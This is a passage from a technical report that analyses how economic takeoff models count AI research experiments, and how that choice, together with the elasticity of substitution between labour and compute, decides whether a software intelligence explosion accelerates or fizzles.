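φ + λ(1 − S) + λSe > 1

The rules for counting experiments differ only in e, which is 0 under the raw-compute and near-frontier rules and 1 under the fixed-capability rule.

S has a practical meaning as well. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's elasticity equals its share of spending. If experiments account for 60% of the cost of research, S is 0.6. In the CES function,

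S = γE^ρ / [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]

so S changes as labour and experiments grow at different speeds, unless σ is exactly 1.

### Conditions for an explosion

Start with raw compute, where e is 0 and the third route disappears. Labour keeps growing while E stands still. If σ is below 1, experiments become the scarce input and S approaches 1, which shuts down the labour route as well. Only φ is left. If σ is exactly 1, S stays at γ forever. (Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case.) If σ is above 1, labour takes over, S approaches 0, and the whole of λ survives. These are Whitfill and Wu's conditions:

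| | Raw compute or near-frontier | Fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

For any φ below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1. The Cobb-Douglas condition is the same as r(1 − γ) > 1, which is harder to meet. If γ is a half, r has to be above 2.

When hardware and its division are fixed, K_res and K_res/K_tra are both constants, so the near-frontier rule gives the same conditions as raw compute. For a given σ, the condition on fixed hardware therefore doesn't depend on whether experiments must grow with the frontier or the right input is raw compute.

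The fixed-capability column needs a separate derivation. Both inputs now contain A, and since F has constant returns to scale, A comes out as a factor:

F(A · K_res, A · K_inf/c) = A · F(K_res, K_inf/c)

Everything left inside F is constant, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+λ). The elasticity of substitution no longer appears in the condition because it measures how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and here neither input becomes scarce relative to the other.

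This matters most when σ is below 1, meaning strong complementarity. Whitfill and Wu's condition is then φ > 1, which they find implausible, but the fixed-capability rule requires only φ + λ > 1. If φ and λ are both 0.6, for example, their sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates under that rule. Under the other two rules, the corresponding long-run value is 0.6, and progress fizzles.

In this model, A keeps growing even in a fizzle. With φ at 0.6 and research effort stuck at its ceiling, A eventually grows roughly as time to the power of 2.5, so each doubling takes about 1.3 times as long as the one before, indefinitely.

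### Where raw compute and near-frontier experiments part ways

The two rules give different answers once the company buys chips. Suppose research compute and training compute both triple every year, and labour is so plentiful that only experiments limit progress. Under the raw-compute rule, E also triples every year. Since A grows in proportion to F^r, an r of 1.5 means software improves by a factor of 3^1.5, or about five, each year. Under the near-frontier rule, E does not grow at all, because training compute grows as fast as research compute. Software progress slows towards zero even though the company has three times as many chips each year. To avoid this, the company would need to increase research compute faster than training compute.

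(Scaling up may have another cost that neither rule includes. Whitfill and Wu suspect that algorithms lose some of their quality as training compute rises, since a method that is good for GPT-2 may be bad for GPT-4. They mention that one could add a term for this.)

The choice of rule also affects the estimate of σ from past data. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ by comparing the ratio of compute to labour at four AI companies with the relative price of the two. If the input is raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages, the estimate is 2.58. If the input is near-frontier experiments, which became more expensive relative to wages, the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

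So the near-frontier rule can still change the outcome on fixed hardware, through σ. Assuming that raw compute is what matters, and using the matching σ estimate of 2.58, leads to the condition in the bottom row of the table, φ + λ > 1, while assuming that experiments must be near-frontier leads to the one in the top row, φ > 1. Using the σ from one rule in the equation for the other would be a mistake, because the two numbers measure the substitutability of different things.

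The fixed-capability rule would need another estimate of σ. If better software lets each computation do more, the effective price of an experiment fell even faster than the price of compute, so the same purchases imply a weaker response to price and a lower σ. Whitfill and Wu report a check with adjusted compute prices in which the raw-compute estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing from substitutes to complements. That would be a serious concern for someone who measures experiments in raw compute, but it hardly matters under the fixed-capability rule, whose condition does not include σ.

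### Between full proportion and none

So far e has been either 0 or 1, but the required size of experiments might grow with the frontier run less than proportionally. To illustrate that case, this report introduces a scale exponent, s, which none of the published models above contains. It is the percentage by which a useful experiment's effective compute must rise when the frontier run's effective compute rises by 1%. Experiments can stay at a fixed capability if s = 0, but must remain a constant fraction of the frontier run's effective compute if s = 1.

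On fixed hardware, the frontier's effective compute grows in proportion to A, so each experiment needs A^s times as much effective compute. Better software supplies A times as much effective compute for research. The number of experiments therefore grows as

E ∝ A^(1−s)

If s = 1/3 and A rises 1,000-fold, a useful experiment needs ten times as much effective compute as before but only a hundredth of the physical compute, so the company can run 100 times as many. The extrapolation factor x also rises 100-fold, because each experiment is 100 times smaller relative to the frontier.

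Putting e = 1 − s into the test for acceleration gives, for φ below 1,

r(1 − S · s) > 1

The share of research that depends on experiments (S) and the extent to which experiments must grow (s) affect the condition only through their product. If σ is above 1, S goes to 0 and the condition is r > 1 for any s. In the Cobb-Douglas case, S is γ, so the condition is r(1 − γs) > 1. If the inputs are strong complements, experiments limit all research, so S is close to 1 from the start and the condition is r(1 − s) > 1. Any σ below 1 eventually leads to the same condition.

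A worked case shows how much can depend on s. Let λ and φ both be 0.6, so that r is 1.5, and let experiments be the binding input. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(0.2 − 0.6s). After ten doublings of A, which is about a thousandfold improvement:

- at s = 0, the growth rate is 4 times what it was at the start;
- at s = 1/3, it is unchanged;
- at s = 1, it is 16 times lower.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months in each case, the starting point Chan and colleagues use, the ten doublings take about 26 months at s = 0, 45 months at s = 1/3, and more than 17 years at s = 1. The hardware, diminishing returns and AI researchers are the same in all three cases.

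Progress accelerates when s is under a threshold that depends only on r and γ. The values of r below are the ends of the range of central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, plus the value from the worked case.

| r | Threshold s, strong complements | Threshold s, Cobb-Douglas with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

With strong complements, experiments that must grow half as fast as the frontier in proportional terms exceed the threshold, even at the most favourable r in the table. With Cobb-Douglas and r at 1.9, almost any s is low enough. These thresholds are uncertain because the estimates of r have wide error bars. The formulas also define r over all research effort, whereas Chan and colleagues count only increases in labour, which they say gives a lower value than counting every input.

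The threshold doesn't show how sharply progress speeds up or fades, which depends on φ and λ separately. An r of 1.5 could also come from φ = 0 and λ = 1.5. The threshold would be the same, but at s = 1 the growth rate would fall about 1,000-fold over ten doublings instead of 16-fold.

Nobody has measured s. But if the compute needed to train a model from scratch falls more slowly than the compute needed to run one, as Greenblatt expects in an *Appendix* on algorithmic improvement and labour, the gap has the same effect as a positive s. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute falls 40-fold while running compute falls 100-fold. The number of from-scratch experiments at a fixed capability then grows roughly as the workforce to the power of 0.8. This is equivalent to an s of 0.2, even without any need for experiments to grow with the frontier. With r at 1.5, an explosion would still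 occur. With r at 1.2 and strong complements, the gap would be just enough to prevent one.

### The long run can be a long way off

All of these conditions describe long-run behavior, which can take a very long time to appear when complementarity is mild. For example, with σ = 0.83, equal weights, λ and φ still at 0.6, and s = 0.5, r(1 − s) is 0.75, so the long-run outcome is a fizzle.

But S starts at a half and rises only slowly, because experiments do grow, though more slowly than labour. At the start r(1 − S · s) is 1.125, so progress accelerates. It keeps accelerating slightly for ten doublings, at which point the growth rate is about 19% above its starting value. The growth rate then declines. After twenty doublings, when software is a million times more efficient, it is back to about where it began, so a company in this position would never notice that its condition for an explosion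 had failed.

This example assumes that labour and experiments matter equally at the start, which describes a company with human researchers better than one that has just automated them. Chan and colleagues compare thousands of human researchers with at least millions of AI ones. If automation multiplies labour by 1,000 in one step, S jumps to 0.8 and the acceleration never begins. Progress still immediately becomes about four times faster than before automation, and it is nearly three times faster after ten doublings. Whether to call that a fizzle is partly a matter of taste, because it lacks the self-sustaining acceleration that defines a software intelligence explosion but would still produce several years of software progress, at the old pace, each year.

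At s = 1, the same company would start with the same fourfold speed-up but lose it well before the tenth doubling. So s matters a great deal here too, even though both cases fail the long-run condition and no threshold separates them.

### What the algebra leaves out

The equation puts no upper limit on A. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that progress might stall much earlier, for example because neural networks reach their best possible performance for a given amount of compute, or because there isn't enough suitable training data.

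Even if every condition holds, the outcome depends on how much further software can improve. In the worked case with s = 0, a tenfold increase in the growth rate requires a 100,000-fold improvement in A. If software can improve only 1,000-fold before it nears a ceiling, growth never exceeds four times its starting rate. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress there would be before the explosion ends. They give about a 60% chance that it compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into less than one.

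The equation also lets every gain in A speed up research immediately. In the worked case with s = 0, A reaches infinity about 35 months after the start, which no one expects to happen in reality. Ord replaces the continuous equation with a series of rounds. In each round, AI systems make an improvement and build it into their successors before the next round starts, which takes some "generation time". If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, A cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential despite these delays. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up until the rounds were as short as possible, continue as a very fast exponential, and then level off.

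Delays may become important quite early. By the eleventh doubling at s = 0, A doubles in about five weeks, while Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can currently take three months or more. A company could respond by packing more improvements into each run, or by training an existing model further. Its experiments would also take time, and how much again depends on how they are counted. On the same chips, a fixed-capability experiment gets shorter as A rises, but a near-frontier experiment takes as long as before. A company that depended on a sequence of near-frontier experiments therefore could not speed up the sequence, even with unlimited researchers.

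The derivations also hold σ constant, but it might change. AI researchers might substitute easily for experiments at first, by catching bugs and choosing better tests, then find it much harder once they had exhausted those gains. Progress would then accelerate while σ was above 1 and fizzle after it fell below 1. σ could instead rise if the company learned to organise its research around scarce experiments. The scale exponent s could also change. It might be near 0 for improvements that small models can reveal and near 1 for the rest.

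Cunningham and colleagues argue that one can apply their test without knowing the shape of F, by measuring the total elasticity directly and tracking it over time. This would show whether progress was accelerating when the measurement was made. But Ord shows that once the model is more general than a simple power of A, returns over a finite period are not enough to determine whether growth will eventually explode.

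## What published takeoff models assume

Most published takeoff models measure experiments in raw compute or leave them out. Whitfill and Wu are unusual in testing a model that divides research compute by training compute. The best-known forecasts are therefore little help in predicting what would happen if experiments had to grow with frontier training runs.

Modellers estimate r, the returns to research effort, from past data, and the estimate depends on how they count experiments. Anyone who changes that part of a model therefore also needs to re-estimate r before rerunning it. In some models, once r is re-estimated, assuming that experiments must be near frontier scale makes an intelligence explosion look more likely.

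### Models without a separate input for experiments

Eth and Davidson measure past research effort by the number of human researchers and include no term for the experiments they ran. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider system, in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher economic output funds more research. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

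Ord restates the core of their set-up as L = C · A, where C is all the compute devoted to AI research. Substituting this into the idea-production equation makes dA/dt proportional to C^λ · A^(φ+λ), because the researchers need no separate supply of experiments. The fixed-capability rule gives the same power of A because the compute needed to run an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher.

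Davidson and colleagues report that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI automates further tasks fast enough. Faster automation addresses a shortage of human labour better than a shortage of chips, because automating a task does not produce chips. Their economic loop could help by paying for more chips, but not under the near-frontier rule if training runs grew as fast as the chip supply.

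Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and states openly that the model therefore does not describe how a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion. In the model, AI progress raises the share of research tasks that AI can do and gets more work out of each chip on the tasks AI already does. The tasks are complements, so the slower of these two effects determines the overall pace, and both must have returns above 1 for an explosion.

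Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the first effect and 1.07 for the second. An explosion occurs in 49% of random draws of the uncertain parameters. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Suppose this model included experiments as a third complement. On fixed hardware, the number of experiments would never grow under the raw-compute or near-frontier rule, so the 49% would fall to zero in the long run, though a large temporary speed-up could still occur. If the compute needed per experiment instead fell as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, the 49% would hardly change. The uncertainty Tadepalli leaves out could therefore matter as much as everything the simulation varies.

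*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) accounts for the time experiments take but not their size. In standard models, a company can speed up research without limit by adding researchers. Trammell instead limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide, coordinate and combine their work. Parallelization is limited partly because training runs contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps, so extra chips allow more runs side by side but do not shorten each one.

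If this technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Trammell does not specify how large an experiment must be, but the required size would affect which case applies. If experiments must be near frontier scale, the slower cases are more likely, because better software does not shorten experiments of that size.

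### A limited supply of experiments

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, published by Open Philanthropy, simulates software research, hardware research and spending together. In its median simulation, AI goes from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them in about three years.

In its review of earlier models, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists experiment compute as one of the inputs to research in Davidson's model. Its short summary of that model does not specify whether better software multiplies this input. Davidson's model allows the largest training run to take a growing fraction of the world's chips. If experiments had to grow with that run, a company might be able to do fewer of them as takeoff proceeded, even though it had more hardware.

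The AI 2027 team tried simulating individual experiments. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 experiments, each with its own times for design, programming, running and analysis, and its own expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ten research teams draw from the pool. A team with better research judgement, or "taste", looks at more candidates before choosing one. When a team completes an experiment, the efficiency gain raises effective compute, which speeds up every later stage of research except the run itself. The simulation separately accounts for better monitoring, which can shorten the run.

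Each team can run only three experiments at once. If every experiment takes two weeks, even a team whose researchers work instantly can finish at most 1.5 experiments a week. According to a note in the pseudocode, the limit of three should probably rise over time.

This simulation doesn't tie an experiment's compute to the size of the frontier run, but it behaves somewhat like the near-frontier rule, because growth in physical compute improves the AI systems without letting the teams run more experiments. The resemblance seems to be a by-product of the fixed limit rather than a deliberate assumption about experiment size.

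AI 2027's main takeoff forecast uses a simpler method. It estimates how long humans would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides that time by a speed-up from automation. The speed-up estimate accounts for compute bottlenecks, but the forecast has no equation for the number of experiments.

Davidson and Houlden do have one. In the notation used so far, their model is

dA/dt = a · A^φ · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ

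where a is a constant, L is proportional to A, and C is compute for experiments. They hold C constant and do not multiply it by software. The formula also sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to exactly 1, which they call an important assumption.

Because C never grows, only the labour part of research can drive acceleration, so their r is λα/(1−φ), where α is the weight on labour. They give r a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal proportional steps. That puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which fits their statement that progress will probably accelerate.

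If C rose in proportion to A, the weight α would drop out. With equal weights on labour and experiments, and everything else unchanged, the median r would double to 2.4 and the chance of acceleration would rise to about 90%. Davidson and Houlden do not report this calculation. It probably overstates the change, because they had already adjusted r by judgement to allow for compute bottlenecks, and anyone who changed the rule would have to revisit that adjustment.

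They test a variant in which some software progress goes into making training runs faster, and their main conclusions still hold. The variant would matter more under the near-frontier rule, because smaller frontier runs would allow smaller experiments.

Some of the evidence on bottlenecks comes from interviews for AI 2027, in which researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. The question did not distinguish between running fewer experiments and running smaller ones. If experiments could not shrink and were the only constraint, a λ of 0.5 would imply a slowdown of 68%. The researchers' lower estimate suggests that they expected to adapt, but it concerns a cut in research compute with frontier training runs at today's size, not runs that keep growing.

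### Research taste times experiment throughput

The new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* comes from AI 2027's forecasters and gives experiments a much larger role. Research effort is the product of two things:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Taste covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Throughput, the amount of experimental work the company gets done, is a CES function of coding labour and experiment compute, with a median ρ of −0.155 (σ of about 0.87). Both inputs have diminishing returns. By default, ten times the experiment compute counts as only about 4.5 times as much, and ten times the coding labour as about 3.2 times.

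The model uses the raw-compute rule, which counts experiment compute as physical compute. The company divides its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and automated coders. Better software improves the coders and the AI systems' taste, but it does not multiply the compute for experiments.

With chips fixed, adding coding labour can raise throughput only up to a ceiling. The forecasters are very unsure how high that ceiling is. Their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. Fully automating coding would speed up research only modestly at the low end, but could do so dramatically at the high end before compute became the limit.

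Taste offers a way past the ceiling. It multiplies throughput from outside the CES function, so a company that cannot run any more experiments can still keep learning more from each. If m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, taste alone produces acceleration when

m > 1 − φ

The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity". With the parameters that one of them, Eli Lifland, chose, it occurs in 38% of simulations. In the median case it does not, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last.

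This makes the forecast depend on an assumption about taste similar to the one at issue in the dispute over extrapolation. The model lets taste rise as a power of effective compute until it approaches a limit, and has no term that would slow this rise if experiments stayed the same physical size. Someone who thinks small runs lack the effects that matter at large scale would doubt that taste can keep rising under those conditions.

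The median case is also close enough to the threshold that the experiment rule could determine whether progress accelerates. A 20% lengthening per doubling means m is about 79% of 1 − φ, so throughput would have to supply only the remaining 21%. If better software multiplied experiment compute, and coding labour grew in proportion to A, throughput would rise by at least 0.5% for each 1% rise in A. That would be enough for acceleration whenever 1 − φ was below about 2.4. This is a rough calculation from the model's default values, and the forecasters do not report such a run.

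The near-frontier rule would push the other way, mainly through hardware. The model allows the company's compute to grow, and under the raw-compute rule this steadily adds experiments. But training and research get fixed shares, so the number of near-frontier experiments would never rise. Simulations without a taste-only singularity would lose one of the things that carries them to superintelligence anyway. (Real companies do not keep the shares fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.)

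AI 2027's timelines model treated labour as the only input to software progress. Adding experiment compute delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year, out of a total revision of roughly five years. This comparison covers the years before full automation, when human labour is still scarce, so the effect on takeoff could be quite different.

The model gives a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raises this to 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research and production. Another reason is that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less experiment compute. This is Eth and Davidson's argument about workable alternatives, which Lifland uses to adjust the simulation's result by judgement, since it is not in the model's equations.

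### Models in which raw compute sets the limit

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go furthest in making progress depend on chips. Their main model has no labour input. Research effort is raw experimental compute, E, so

dA/dt ∝ A^φ · E^λ

Software efficiency eventually grows at r times the growth rate of experimental compute, so if experimental compute stops growing, software progress fades. The paper says explicitly that this rules out a software-only singularity and that the model would stop applying if one began. Citing its forecast as evidence against such a singularity would therefore be circular.

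One published model forecasts time horizon, METR's measure of the longest tasks an AI system can complete at a given reliability. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. Time horizon and OpenAI's research and training compute have both grown exponentially, and the model implies that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On this path, the model predicts that AI will first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

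If better software also multiplied the number of experiments, the result would depend on r. If r was below 1, A would still grow in proportion to compute, though faster. Whitfill and colleagues set the ratio between compute growth and horizon growth from past data, so their long-run forecast of the delay would not change. But if r was above 1, progress would accelerate on fixed chips even with no labour in the model. The model therefore rules out an explosion by assuming both that compute is the bottleneck and that better software does not let the same compute run more experiments.

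The near-frontier rule fits this model badly. If research and training compute had grown together, the number of experiments would have stayed constant and software progress would have faded, but the paper estimates that software efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. Reconciling the two would require adding labour back into the model, as the paper does in an appendix. If the workforce then kept growing while compute slowed, software progress would continue, and the delays would be shorter than the paper forecasts.

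Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, reached a pessimistic result with a less extreme assumption. They set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and raw experimental compute to 1. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, the midpoint of their guess at its share of research spending, which leaves one-third for labour. If AI labour grows while the number of chips stays fixed, an explosion therefore requires r/3 > 1, where r is the returns to research effort. All their estimates of r fall below 1 when divided by three.

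They call this a baseline, not a finding that compute will stop an explosion. The baseline mainly shows that a little complementarity can be enough to prevent one. Even with σ at 1, an r of 2, which would easily produce an explosion with labour alone, falls to 0.67, which is too low for one.

### Why changing the rule changes r

Ho and Whitfill's figures also show why a modeller cannot change the experiment rule and keep the old value of r. They estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Their inputs, as continuous annual rates, are 1.1 for software efficiency (about threefold a year), 1.3 for OpenAI's compute and 0.85 for its staff. Weighting compute by two-thirds and staff by one-third gives a growth rate of 1.15 for research effort, so r is about 0.96. Dividing r by three gives 0.32.

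Research compute over the same period can also be measured in near-frontier experiments. If research and training compute grew at the same rate, the number of these experiments stayed constant. Research effort then grew only through staff, at 0.28, which gives an r of 3.9. After the threefold cut, r is 1.3, still above the threshold.

The fixed-capability rule has the opposite effect on r. Under this rule, the number of past experiments grew with both chips and software, so research effort grew at 1.88, which makes r only 0.58. There is no threefold cut under this rule, but r is still below 1.

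| Rule applied to both past and future | Growth of research effort | r | Value that must exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Near-frontier | 0.28 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Fixed capability | 1.88 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

These recalculations are not Ho and Whitfill's, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. When σ is 1, multiplying experiments by A only raises the exponent that A already has in the equation. Past data cannot be used to separate the two contributions to that exponent, so the raw-compute and fixed-capability rules always lead to the same conclusion about whether there will be an explosion. The near-frontier rule differs because it divides by training compute, which grew quickly in the past but would stop growing on fixed hardware. If software improved threefold a year without any increase in useful experiments, then the lack of new experiments in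 an explosion would match past conditions, but there would be far more AI labour.

A requirement that experiments grow with the frontier would make an explosion unlikely only if labour could not replace those experiments. Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of σ is the evidence that it cannot.

The same issue affects the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than 15%. They estimate that each point gained since early 2025 has raised it by about 9%, based on a reported fourfold speed-up over 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

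The 15% threshold assumes that past experiment input grew as fast as the stock of chips, about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. If it rises in proportion, past research effort grew more slowly and the threshold is lower. With experiments at half of research spending, the threshold would be about 7.7%, below their 9%. Under the fixed-capability rule, it would stay at 15%, as explained above.

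The recalculation shows that the gap between 9% and 15%, which looks like a margin of safety, depends on how one counts experiments. It does not establish that an explosion has begun, because the 9% depends on engineers' impressions of their own productivity, and a threshold passed today could rise if experiments became scarcer relative to labour.

### The models compared

The table's last column contains inferences from the equations, not results the modellers report. For models that omit experiments or already make them depend on compute alone, it describes the rule that would most clearly change the outcome. The entries for Ho and Whitfill, Whitfill and colleagues, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for re-estimating the remaining parameters from past data, while the other entries hold them fixed.

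| Model | How experiments count | Headline result | Likely change under another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model (Open Philanthropy) | An input to research; units not specified in the short summary | About 3 years from 20% to 100% automation | Near-frontier: slower |
| AI 2027 simulation (*Pseudocode for the model*) | At most three running per team, whatever the compute | Main AI 2027 forecast, made separately: each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the last | Fixed capability: faster |
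| Davidson and Houlden | Raw compute, held constant; σ = 1 | About 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress in 1 year | Fixed capability: faster, and acceleration more likely |
| Ho and Whitfill | Raw compute; σ = 1 | Returns cut threefold, to below 1 | Near-frontier: returns above 1 if σ stays at 1, but a fizzle if σ is below 1 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Raw compute, the only research input | Delays of 4 to 7 years for month-long tasks | Fixed capability: same delays, but an explosion becomes possible |
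| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Raw compute, with diminishing returns | Taste-only singularity in 38% of simulations | Fixed capability: faster; near-frontier: slower as hardware grows |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Raw compute | 9% gain per index point, against a threshold of 15% | Near-frontier: lower threshold at first; fixed capability: no change |
| Davidson and colleagues | No separate input in Ord's restatement | Singularity within 6 years | Near-frontier: slower, and possibly a fizzle |
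| Trammell | Limited by time and coordination; size not specified | Explosion, delayed explosion or steady growth | Near-frontier: the slower cases become more likely |
| Tadepalli | Left out | Explosion in 49% of draws | Near-frontier: far fewer explosions if experiments are complements |

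## What AI companies' spending on staff and compute shows

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ for AI research, using what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Before their work, the best-known evidence on whether labour could replace compute came from manufacturing plants.

### How purchases reveal σ

Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is zero, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, so a company buys no extra compute per researcher and its compute bill halves relative to its wage bill. If σ is 1, it buys twice as much compute per researcher and splits its budget as before. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. So if that share rises as compute gets cheaper, we can infer that σ is above 1.

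Whitfill and Wu assume that each company picks the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the amount of research it wants to do. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on either one adds the same amount of research. Write H for staff, w for the wage and p for the price of a unit of compute. The CES function then gives

ln(K_res/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln(γ/(1−γ))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line that relates compute per employee to the relative price of labour.

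The second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. Each one uses K_tra/x units of compute and therefore costs p · K_tra/x. With that price in place of p, the same reasoning gives

ln(K_res/H) = [σ · ln(γ/(1−γ)) − (1−σ) · ln x] + σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln K_tra

The term in K_tra is new. If σ is below 1, a company with growing training runs buys more research compute per employee even when prices don't change, because each experiment has become larger. Whitfill and Wu add K_tra to the regression and again use the coefficient on ln(w/p) as the estimate of σ. Both regressions give each company its own constant, so permanent differences between companies do not affect the estimate.

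### Two answers from the same purchases

The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the date ranges in the paper add up to only 25. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include sales and operations staff. The most reliable wage data come from DeepMind's accounts and from OpenAI's accounts from its years as a nonprofit. For other wages, Whitfill and Wu relied on job postings, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, expressed in operations per dollar. Whitfill and Wu calculated each company's training compute for a year by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for the models it released that year.

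The raw-compute estimate of σ, 2.58, has a standard error of 0.34. The near-frontier estimate, −0.10, has a standard error of 0.18.

In the model, σ can't be negative, because a company would then minimize its costs by using more experiments per researcher when experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. Whitfill and Wu therefore interpret −0.10 as roughly zero, meaning that experiments and researchers are strong complements.

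The same purchases can support both answers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose wages stay flat, the price of compute falls tenfold, and a company ends up with 380 times as much research compute per employee. Compute per employee has risen by a much larger factor than its price has fallen, which implies a σ of 2.58. Now suppose training runs also grew 1,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much as before, but the company can still run 38% as many per employee, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

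### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | Firm-years | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
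| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

An unobserved change, such as a rise in researchers' productivity, could have increased both wages and the use of compute. To address this, Whitfill and Wu based the estimates in the last row on only the part of the relative price that they could predict from general wages for skilled workers in each company's area. The prediction is strong for raw compute, but for near-frontier experiments it is slightly weaker than economists usually require.

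With only four companies, the standard errors are unreliable. When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in their data, the two main standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42. Both estimates are still more than two standard errors from 1, one above it and one below.

The raw-compute estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1, so data from those years alone cannot establish whether raw compute and labour are substitutes or complements. One reader of an early version noticed that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, which makes companies' recent behaviour weak evidence for either view.

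Whitfill and Wu call the adjusted-price results "qualitatively similar" to the main ones, although 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold at issue. The adjustment came from an online discussion of whether better software makes experiments cheaper. To make it, they assumed that software efficiency, A, doubled every eight months, and multiplied the relative price w/p by A.

There seems to be a mistake in this check. If better software makes each unit of compute do more, the company also has more effective compute, so A belongs on both sides:

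ln(A · K_res/H) = σ · ln(A · w/p) + constant

The equation that Whitfill and Wu gave in the discussion has A only on the right-hand side. With A on both sides, σ should come out above 1 again. If prices, purchases and software all followed steady trends, the two published estimates imply a σ of about 1.5. Spending also suggests a σ above 1, because compute's share of the budget rose as compute got cheaper in the main estimate, and that share is the same whether compute is measured in physical or effective units. The estimate of 0.89 is therefore probably an artefact of leaving A off the left-hand side, though accounting for software gains brings the raw-compute estimate much closer to 1.

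### Research compute was an assumption

The near-frontier estimates look steadier than the raw-compute ones, since every version gives a σ near zero or below it. Much of that steadiness comes from Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute was one third of training compute for every company in every year. They based this on the only figure they had, a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

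If research compute (K_res) is always a third of training compute (K_tra), and a near-frontier experiment uses 1/x of the compute of a training run, then every company runs x/3 such experiments. By assumption, then, DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI in 2024 ran the same number. The price of such an experiment rose enormously over those years, yet no company in the data ran fewer of them. We would expect this pattern if companies could not do without experiments, but the one-third assumption produces it for any company.

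The effect on the regression is easy to see after substituting K_tra/3 for K_res:

ln K_tra − ln H − ln 3 = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln K_tra

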